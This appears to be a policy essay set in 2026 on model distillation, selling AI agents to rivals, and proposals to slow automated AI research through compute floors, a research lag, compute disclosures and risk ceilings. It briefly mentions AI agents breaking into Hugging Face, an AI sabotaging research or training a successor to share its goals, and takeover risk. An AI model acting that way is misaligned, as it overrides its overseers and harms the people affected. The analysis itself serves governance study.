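Distillation probably explains much of how quickly these developers learned to build good reasoning models and agents, but little of how they built the underlying large networks. Nobody has measured how much of their overall progress came from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the US government's disclosures nor Anthropic's include such a measurement.

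ByteDance could help show how much copying matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers in 2023 from distilling rivals' models, and accepted that this would slow their progress (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance keeps up with Chinese developers that did distil, copying probably matters less than the agencies think.

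#### What a copier still lacks

A developer that copies a released model still needs chips to serve its customers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A developer also needs chips to train on what it has copied, so Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. The White House has accused Moonshot of using both banned Nvidia chips and Claude's outputs. If both accusations are true, the outputs alone were not enough.

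A rival also can't start copying a model until it is on sale, so it trails the leader's best internal model by the time between internal use and public release, plus the time it takes to copy. Anthropic used the first Mythos model for 15 weeks before releasing Fable 5, and K3 came out five weeks after that. Even if K3 had been a perfect copy of Fable 5, it would have been 20 weeks behind what Anthropic's own researchers had.

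A copier can still get ahead on some things by combining what it learns from several teachers and then improving the result with its own reinforcement learning. K3 took first place in a public ranking for front-end coding, ahead of Fable 5. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it also beat Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier weeks earlier, in a broader ranking of text answers. Both rankings depend on which answers people prefer, so they may overstate how well a model does on longer and harder work. Epoch AI's broader measure puts the average lag for downloadable models at four months.

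### Buying the agent to do AI research

Several of the same developers used Claude for AI research and development as well as for training their models on its outputs. Alibaba used it to build its systems for developing models, create reinforcement learning environments and study new network designs. Z.ai used it to score and filter training data and to write tasks with solutions and tests. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used it to write a distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for its software development. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much time the developers saved.

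In a takeoff, rival developers could gain more from using a released agent than from distilling it. To benefit from distillation, a developer first has to train a new model on the agent's outputs, and that model will probably be weaker than the agent. A developer that uses the agent directly gets its full ability on the first day.

The agent also runs on the seller's chips, so a rival short of compute can rent the AI labour and keep its own chips for experiments. This eases the compute bottleneck that limits OpenBrain in AI 2027. A subscription to an American agent also lets a Chinese developer under export controls use American chips.

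Charging a markup gives the seller some protection from rivals. If the seller charges three times its serving cost, as Anthropic may have done in the third quarter of 2026, a rival gets a third as much AI labour for its money as the seller does. If AI also did all the research at both companies, and both had equal compute for experiments, Greenblatt's exponents imply that the rival's algorithms would improve about 55 per cent as fast as the seller's. Flat-rate subscriptions weaken this protection, since heavy users can pay much less per token.

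A company can't easily sell agents for other work while refusing to sell them for AI research. An agent that fixes a bank's software can also fix training code, and many honest customers train their own small models. The company could block all AI research by outsiders, but it would lose some of its most enthusiastic customers and would often have to guess what a piece of code was for.

### Proof of what is possible, and stolen weights

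Even rivals who never use a strong model learn from its release that a goal is achievable, so they can put more people and chips on it with less fear of wasting them. OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the model's full reasoning hidden. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. It's hard to say how much knowing that the approach worked sped DeepSeek up, because US agencies say the company was also distilling American models by then.

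Withholding a model from sale doesn't by itself stop rivals from learning what it can do. Anthropic refused to sell Mythos Preview to the public but published the model's results in April 2026, so every rival knew its capabilities. A company would also have to keep its results secret, which is difficult when it employs thousands of people and needs to impress investors.

Stealing a model's weights would give a thief far more than collecting its outputs, because the thief could run the complete model without safeguards or usage limits. Customers of a closed model never receive its weights, but a company that serves millions of customers usually has to keep copies in more data centres, some run by cloud companies, and defend each one. OpenAI said the people behind the July campaign did not get into its databases, and Anthropic's accusations also concern outputs.

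A model kept in-house can still be stolen. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain never sells. Selling a small distilled model instead of the full one reduces the added risk of theft, because the data centres that serve customers then hold copies of the weaker model.

### Defences and what they cost in sales

The easiest defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Claude now gives customers only a summary of it, which makes the transcripts less useful for training rival models. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to see why an agent made a mistake, and the editing restriction means developers who had good reasons to edit a conversation have to work differently.

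Checking who the customers are can cost more. Anthropic gives up a large market by not selling Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Elsewhere, it can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. False alarms annoy paying customers, and large businesses may be reluctant to rely on a supplier that could suspend them.

The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen data is less useful. This seems riskier than refusing, because a customer who is wrongly suspected would notice a refusal and could complain, but may not notice a slightly worse answer and may build something on it.

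American developers' terms forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. This ban restrains companies that a US court can reach and gives the seller grounds for closing accounts, but it didn't stop the campaigns of 2026.

#### Holding back the model

Delaying release is the most expensive defence, because the company gives up all the revenue from its best model until release. But it does seem to keep that model from being copied. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were not on general sale.

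The benefit didn't last long. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that by late September Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Less than six months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and restricted it because of its hacking skills.

One reason may be that a company achieves much less by making its own model hard to copy, or keeping it off the market, if another company sells one that is nearly as good. According to Anthropic's account of how Z.ai prepared for that release, Z.ai first tried to copy hacking skills from Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results poor. It then turned to the best model of another American company and used the older Opus 4.6 to grade the answers.

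#### What the US government did

In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described coordinated campaigns that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". In July he accused Moonshot by name, and officials threatened sanctions. The agencies' joint advisory of 8 September named six companies and asked American developers to detect suspicious use, alter their responses and share information with each other. China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day as lacking "factual and legal grounds", in the words of eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

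The White House has not tried to ban all distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), it treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, and industrial-scale distillation through fraud, evasion or broken terms as theft. A complete ban would hurt American companies that distil their own models. Sanctions would also hurt the many American companies that use cheap Chinese models, and nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off their access.

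None of these measures touches a rival that buys an agent openly and uses it to work faster.

### Months given away and months gained

A release speeds up the seller's research by bringing in revenue, and it speeds up rivals' research through the channels above. The two effects can be compared in months of progress. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a company is 12 months from an AI that can do all AI research, and its nearest rival is 15 months away. If the company sells its best model, the revenue pays for 50 per cent more research compute, which it can rent at once. In Gan's formula with e set to 1/2, research goes 22 per cent faster, and the company finishes in 9.8 months. The release saves the company 2.2 months, and its lead grows if the release saves the rival less time than that.

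Using its own models, the rival does research at 1.5 times the pace of humans alone. With the seller's agent, it works at twice the human pace for six months, until the seller cuts off access. In those six months it does research that would take humans alone 12 months, instead of 9. The rival would have needed two months to do the extra research with its own models, so it finishes in 13 months instead of 15. The seller's lead still grows slightly, from 3 months to 3.2.

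A stronger agent reverses the result. If it lets the rival work at three times the human pace, the rival does 18 months of research in those six months and finishes after nine months, before the seller does.

The seller's gain depends on how much compute the revenue buys and how strongly research responds to it.

| Extra research compute | Months saved if e = 1/4 | If e = 1/2 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
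| 25% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

If the chips arrive six months late, the 2.2 months in the middle of the table shrink to 1.1. The rival gets the agent immediately, so a delay in buying compute always makes selling less attractive.

The same calculation supports OpenBrain's decision to keep Agent-3 to itself. When Agent-3 first appears, it lets OpenBrain work at four times the old human pace. Suppose rivals could work at twice the human pace with their own models. Four months with Agent-3 would bring them forward by another four months, and OpenBrain's lead is only 3 to 9 months. OpenBrain has nine months of takeoff left when Agent-3 appears, so even if the revenue from selling it immediately doubled OpenBrain's research compute, OpenBrain would save only 2.6 months with e at 1/2.

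The leading American companies in 2026 were in a much closer race, so a rival that couldn't buy one company's agent could buy or build something almost as good. A company therefore gave its closest competitors very little by selling, and lost customers by refusing. Developers further behind, such as those in China, gain more from the sale, but a company worried mainly about its nearest rival may not mind. Each American company can reason this way and be right about its own sales, but their combined sales move every developer behind them forward by months.

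## Rules that would make companies sell more and research less

A chip serving customers isn't being used to improve the next model, so a government could slow a takeoff by making AI companies sell more. In 2026, that idea developed from a line in a scenario into a set of detailed proposals.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. They did not want an immediate slowdown.

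A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman, who usually argues for faster progress, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories didn't say what pacing would involve. A report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, criticized the word as vague enough to cover many different policies (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*).

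### A pause, two floors and a lag

The AI Futures Project published its own proposal in early August, after about a week of brainstorming. It suggested that the government start with the simplest rule and later move to better rules that are harder to administer.

The simplest rule is a floor of 100 per cent, under which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. This amounts to a pause, since no chips are left for training, but the companies keep their income. The pause would not be quite complete, because a company could stockpile training data before the rule began, and its human researchers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

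The next step is to require companies to reserve at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Outside auditors with the same access as employees would check the split. They would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, because most projects involve both, so companies would also have to publish the code and results of everything they run on the chips reserved for safety. A company that used those chips to improve its models would then fund all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

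Publication could also make safety experiments less relevant, because researchers may keep the company's best methods out of them to avoid leaks. The group would therefore allow some redactions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and start the safety floor at about 5 per cent while auditors learn what works.

The third rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. It wouldn't limit how they split compute between sales and research. Companies could still sell their newest model immediately, so the public would have better AI than their own researchers, the reverse of OpenBrain's policy in AI 2027. The lag would also delay the point when an AI doing research is capable enough to sabotage it or train its successor to share its goals. If AI turns out to speed up research only slightly, a nine-month-old model is nearly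 as good as a new one and the rule would barely slow research, so people who doubt that a fast takeoff is coming have less reason to oppose it.

The group recommends the floors or the lag, but not both. All its members would begin strict pacing around when AI fully automates coding, but they disagree about whether to begin sooner.

### How much time the rules would buy

When it modelled the floors, the AI Futures Project assumed that published safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. It found that the lag allows faster progress than the floors do when capability is low, and slower progress when it is high.

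Gan's formula for research speed gives a rough idea of how large these effects are. The table shows the solution to his equation under each rule, starting on the first day of the takeoff. "Halfway" means the midpoint of his capability scale.

| Rule | Compute for capabilities research | Months to halfway | Months from there to the end | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18 months |
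| 70% floor for customers, 5% spent on safety | 25% | 18.8 | 3.3 | 22 months |
| 70% and 25% floors, no leakage | 5% | 29.2 | 4.0 | 33 months |
| The same floors with leakage | in effect 10% | 24.4 | 3.7 | 28 months |
| Nine-month lag | 50% | 19.6 | 6.0 | 26 months |

By itself, the customer floor halves the compute for research but lengthens the takeoff by only four months, because speed falls proportionally less than compute and the company's stock of chips keeps growing. Most of the delay in the third and fourth rows comes from the safety floor.

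The last row matches the pattern in the AI Futures Project's modelling. The floors add nearly all of their time before the halfway point. The lag adds about three months after the halfway point, when an old model is furthest behind the newest one.

Real companies may be further from a 70 per cent floor than Gan's scenario assumes. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and estimates that less than a third of it went on serving customers. This is better evidence than the quarterly totals, which had made a share above 40 per cent look likely. On his estimate, serving customers cost Anthropic at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 60 cents in 2025, which is a much steeper fall than seemed plausible from the totals alone. A 70 per cent floor would make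 Anthropic more than double the share of compute it uses to serve customers.

### Waiting for a danger sign

Fist and colleagues propose preparing for pacing without starting it. The government would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move chips and staff out of that work. Those resources could go to spreading existing AI more widely, which includes serving customers, or to making further automation safer.

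They suggest three thresholds purely as illustrations: the speed at which models improve, an AI that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, and an AI that can design a biological weapon that is cheap to make. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models, would draw up guidelines in advance, including plans for moving the chips while keeping the companies in business.

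Fist and colleagues also set five tests for any such policy. It should target only serious and irreversible harms, not slow the spread of existing AI, sacrifice little if the danger never comes, not penalise cautious companies and countries, and not create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. A permanent 70 per cent floor would do well on the second test but badly on the third, because companies would give up most of their research even if automated research never proved dangerous.

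The conditional version has the opposite weakness, because it depends on noticing the danger in time. In Gan's scenario, the company covers the upper half of the capability scale in the last three months. If the threshold were at halfway and a government took three months to confirm that the company had crossed it and then act, it would be too late. Fist and colleagues wrote in August that there was still little evidence of AI speeding up progress in general. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, so a threshold based on speed could have gone from hypothetical to urgent within months.

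### Publishing the split

Enforcing any of these rules requires someone to check what a company's chips are doing, because a company could break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even the lag, which doesn't mention compute, requires this check.

Larsen and Dean describe how the reporting could work:

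1. The company logs every job its chips do, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, the model and the data. The log also records whether the output goes into training.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100e and sorts the jobs into categories. A project that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of around 30 projects that it counted as something other than capabilities research. It picks these at random, with bigger projects more likely to come up.
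4. An outside auditor checks the report.

Their example shows the same company before and after it moves compute away from research. The figures are illustrative.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

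The 66 per cent includes 2 percentage points of customer use that the company later trains on. Leaving those out gives the 64 per cent in the sample disclosure.

In Gan's formula, a cut from 66 to 20 per cent makes research 45 per cent slower. A takeoff that would have lasted 18 months would last about 25. Larsen and Dean also consider a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

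A company could misreport its figures, so Larsen and Dean want companies to be legally liable for what they disclose. They would start with the safety frameworks that California already requires, then move to financial filings or a dedicated law. Fist and colleagues would also like companies to publish how they divide their compute, but they oppose requiring this by law and would limit compulsory disclosure to risk management. Voluntary figures would help researchers but would be a poor basis for a floor, because the companies furthest below it would have the most reason not to publish.

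In September, state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California proposed an approach that doesn't wait for Congress. They called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and let third parties verify it, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### Repeating a year's research with an eighth of the compute

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks what all this delay would achieve. In his model, the danger is that people permanently lose control of AI, and its chance of happening in a given month depends on

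hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which builds up for as long as the company stays at that level. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. If the company uses the usual 5 per cent of its compute for safety, the hazard from a given model halves about every eight months. Using all its compute for safety shortens this to 2.9 months, so twenty times the compute makes safety research less than three times as fast.

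A company that pauses capabilities research loses less than it might seem to, because its stock of chips grows during the pause. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so an eighth of the new stock equals half of the old. The company can therefore start a year late, give research 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50, and reach every level of capability exactly a year later than it otherwise would have. Gan calls this learning first and then replaying. The other seven-eighths of the chips are free for safety research or customers.

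Customers lose services during the learning phase, when all the compute goes to safety, and they wait longer for better models. Gan compares several versions, all with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Months of safety research first | Split during the replay (research / safety / customers) | Services lost over two years | Over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
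| 12 | 12.5% / 87.5% / 0% | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 12 | 12.5% / 5% / 82.5% | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 | 21% / 40% / 39% | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

The five-year losses look small because services are worth much more in the later years, when the company has many more chips and a far better model. At full speed, services over five years are worth nearly 14 times as much as services over two. A business that goes without AI for two and a half years, as in the first row, might still consider its loss large.

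In the second row, customers get more than they would under the AI Futures Project's 70 per cent floor, but only after a year of getting nothing. No company could do this voluntarily, because it would have to pay its bills for a year with no income from its models.

In a companion paper, Gan asks whether the chips for extra safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. In his baseline, customers should give up the chips if they would get more than 63.5 per cent of compute after the takeoff, because slowing research would then hurt them more. If they would get less, research should contribute too. The answer changes if research starts with more than about 64 per cent of compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan notes that, in one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers,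 and he concludes that taking the chips from research would do less harm there. That conclusion holds only if little of the 73 per cent goes on free users or safety.

#### Which inputs are judgements

The 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the one year a rival would need to catch up are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan's compute settings are illustrative.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, though this number matters more than any other in the model. Gan estimates it from another of the group's judgements, that a good system of risk assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would produce this reduction. That implies a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

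Other forecasters think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk is lower, every rule has smaller benefits, but safety research has to be just as productive for the promises in his model to hold.

### Fixing the shares or fixing the risk

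The AI Futures Project mainly wants a limit on risk, and treats the floors and the lag as proxies for one. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company's work is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that probability below a ceiling, such as 1 per cent a month. The group points out that 1 per cent a month is enormous by the standards of aviation regulators, who allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

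A rule that fixes compute shares makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. A ceiling makes the risk predictable instead, but the delay could be any length, because a company whose safety research turns out to be weak has to slow down until it has learned enough. Gan compares the two approaches by setting each rule so that no level of capability arrives more than about a year late, except for a floor for safety research that takes chips only from customers and causes no delay. The table gives the fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

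| Rule | Gan's main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research that improves as compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Year's pause, research chips go to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Safety floor taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |
| Year's pause, all chips go to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | 24.5 rise | 73.7 |
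| Lag on research models | 6.8 | 12.1 rise | 36.0 |

To use up a year, Gan has to set the floors at about 67 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety, and raise the lag from nine months to 21.

Making companies sell everything, the AI Futures Project's first step, achieves little by itself in this model. It stops research for a year, but the company learns about safety only half as fast as usual during that time, and then development resumes. Adding chips for safety makes much more difference than adding chips for customers. The customer floor's main advantage may be political, since companies would resist a rule less if it left them with plenty to sell.

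The table shows that the ceiling could backfire if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes. If it is half as productive, a company needs 25 months of delay to stay under the original ceiling, and if it is a quarter as productive, the company needs 52 months, far more than the year before a rival catches up. Such a long delay can even raise the total risk, because the company spends years running a model that is already fairly dangerous.

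This is partly because of how Gan enforces the ceiling. The company in his model moves chips to safety research only when the danger reaches the limit, in about the thirteenth month. A company that anticipated the limit would start earlier. The policy in the first row of the services table meets the same ceiling and leaves a 2 per cent risk. So the comparison is stronger evidence for early safety research than against ceilings.

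Ceilings on assessed risk also reward precautions that compute shares don't measure, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model that the company caught misbehaving. But the assessors' numbers would be matters of opinion, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are easier to check and apply to every company equally, which is a good reason to start with them.

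### Would the rules work?

A floor brings in more revenue, which a company can spend on chips. Gan's model leaves this out by assuming that compute grows at the same rate under every rule, though he acknowledges that a company could invest to win back its lost speed. The effect is probably modest. Raising customers' share of compute from 45 to 70 per cent gives them 56 per cent more. Even if revenue rose by as much and the company's total compute grew in proportion, research would go only 25 per cent faster than it otherwise would under the floors. Without leakage, the floors cut research speed by 68 per cent. Regulators could also prevent companies from regaining speed this way by capping the amount of research compute as well as its share.

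The larger danger comes when the rule ends. A company that went from using 5 per cent of its compute for research back to 50 per cent would immediately have ten times the research compute, and in Gan's formula its research would go about three times as fast. He finds that catching up quickly can reduce risk, because the company spends less time at each dangerous level, but only if moving twice as fast is no more than twice as dangerous. That condition seems optimistic, because the company's safety staff have to read the results.

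Companies could also use customers as a source of training data. They might train on the conversations, or pay an outside firm to buy model output, filter it and sell it back. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy any AI-generated data, with auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties to enforce this. Companies would then lose feedback that improves their products. The agreement also wouldn't cover customers who use the agents for their own AI research. If one developer sold agents to another, both could meet a required minimum of compute for customers while a good part of the chips were still used for AI research.

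Foreign developers would not have to follow an American rule. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers rely on American methods and on distillation. It argues that the United States could slow down for most of that year and speed up again if China got close. Slower American progress would also leave less to copy or steal. The estimate is a judgement, and an error would be serious because the plan depends on noticing in time that the lead has gone.

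The lag makes this problem worse in one respect, because a foreign developer that got access to a company's newest model could use it for AI research while the company itself was limited to an older one. A lag would therefore need strict controls on who can buy the newest models, and the distillation campaigns of 2026 showed that such controls are hard to enforce.

The AI Futures Project itself objects that fixed shares add most of the extra time too early. With the floors in the earlier table, nine or more of the extra months come before halfway and only about one comes after. The group would prefer more time late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and the AI systems are good enough to help with safety research and government. It suggests adjusting the floors as models improve, which would shift some of the delay later.

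Gan's results favour gaining time early in the takeoff, because safety knowledge gained then offers protection for the rest of it. He also tests a case more favourable to waiting, in which half of early safety knowledge becomes useless as models advance and later research is up to three times as productive. In that case, the best time to begin a year's pause is the tenth month rather than the start. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points more than pausing immediately, and a government that waits has to be sure it will recognise the right time.
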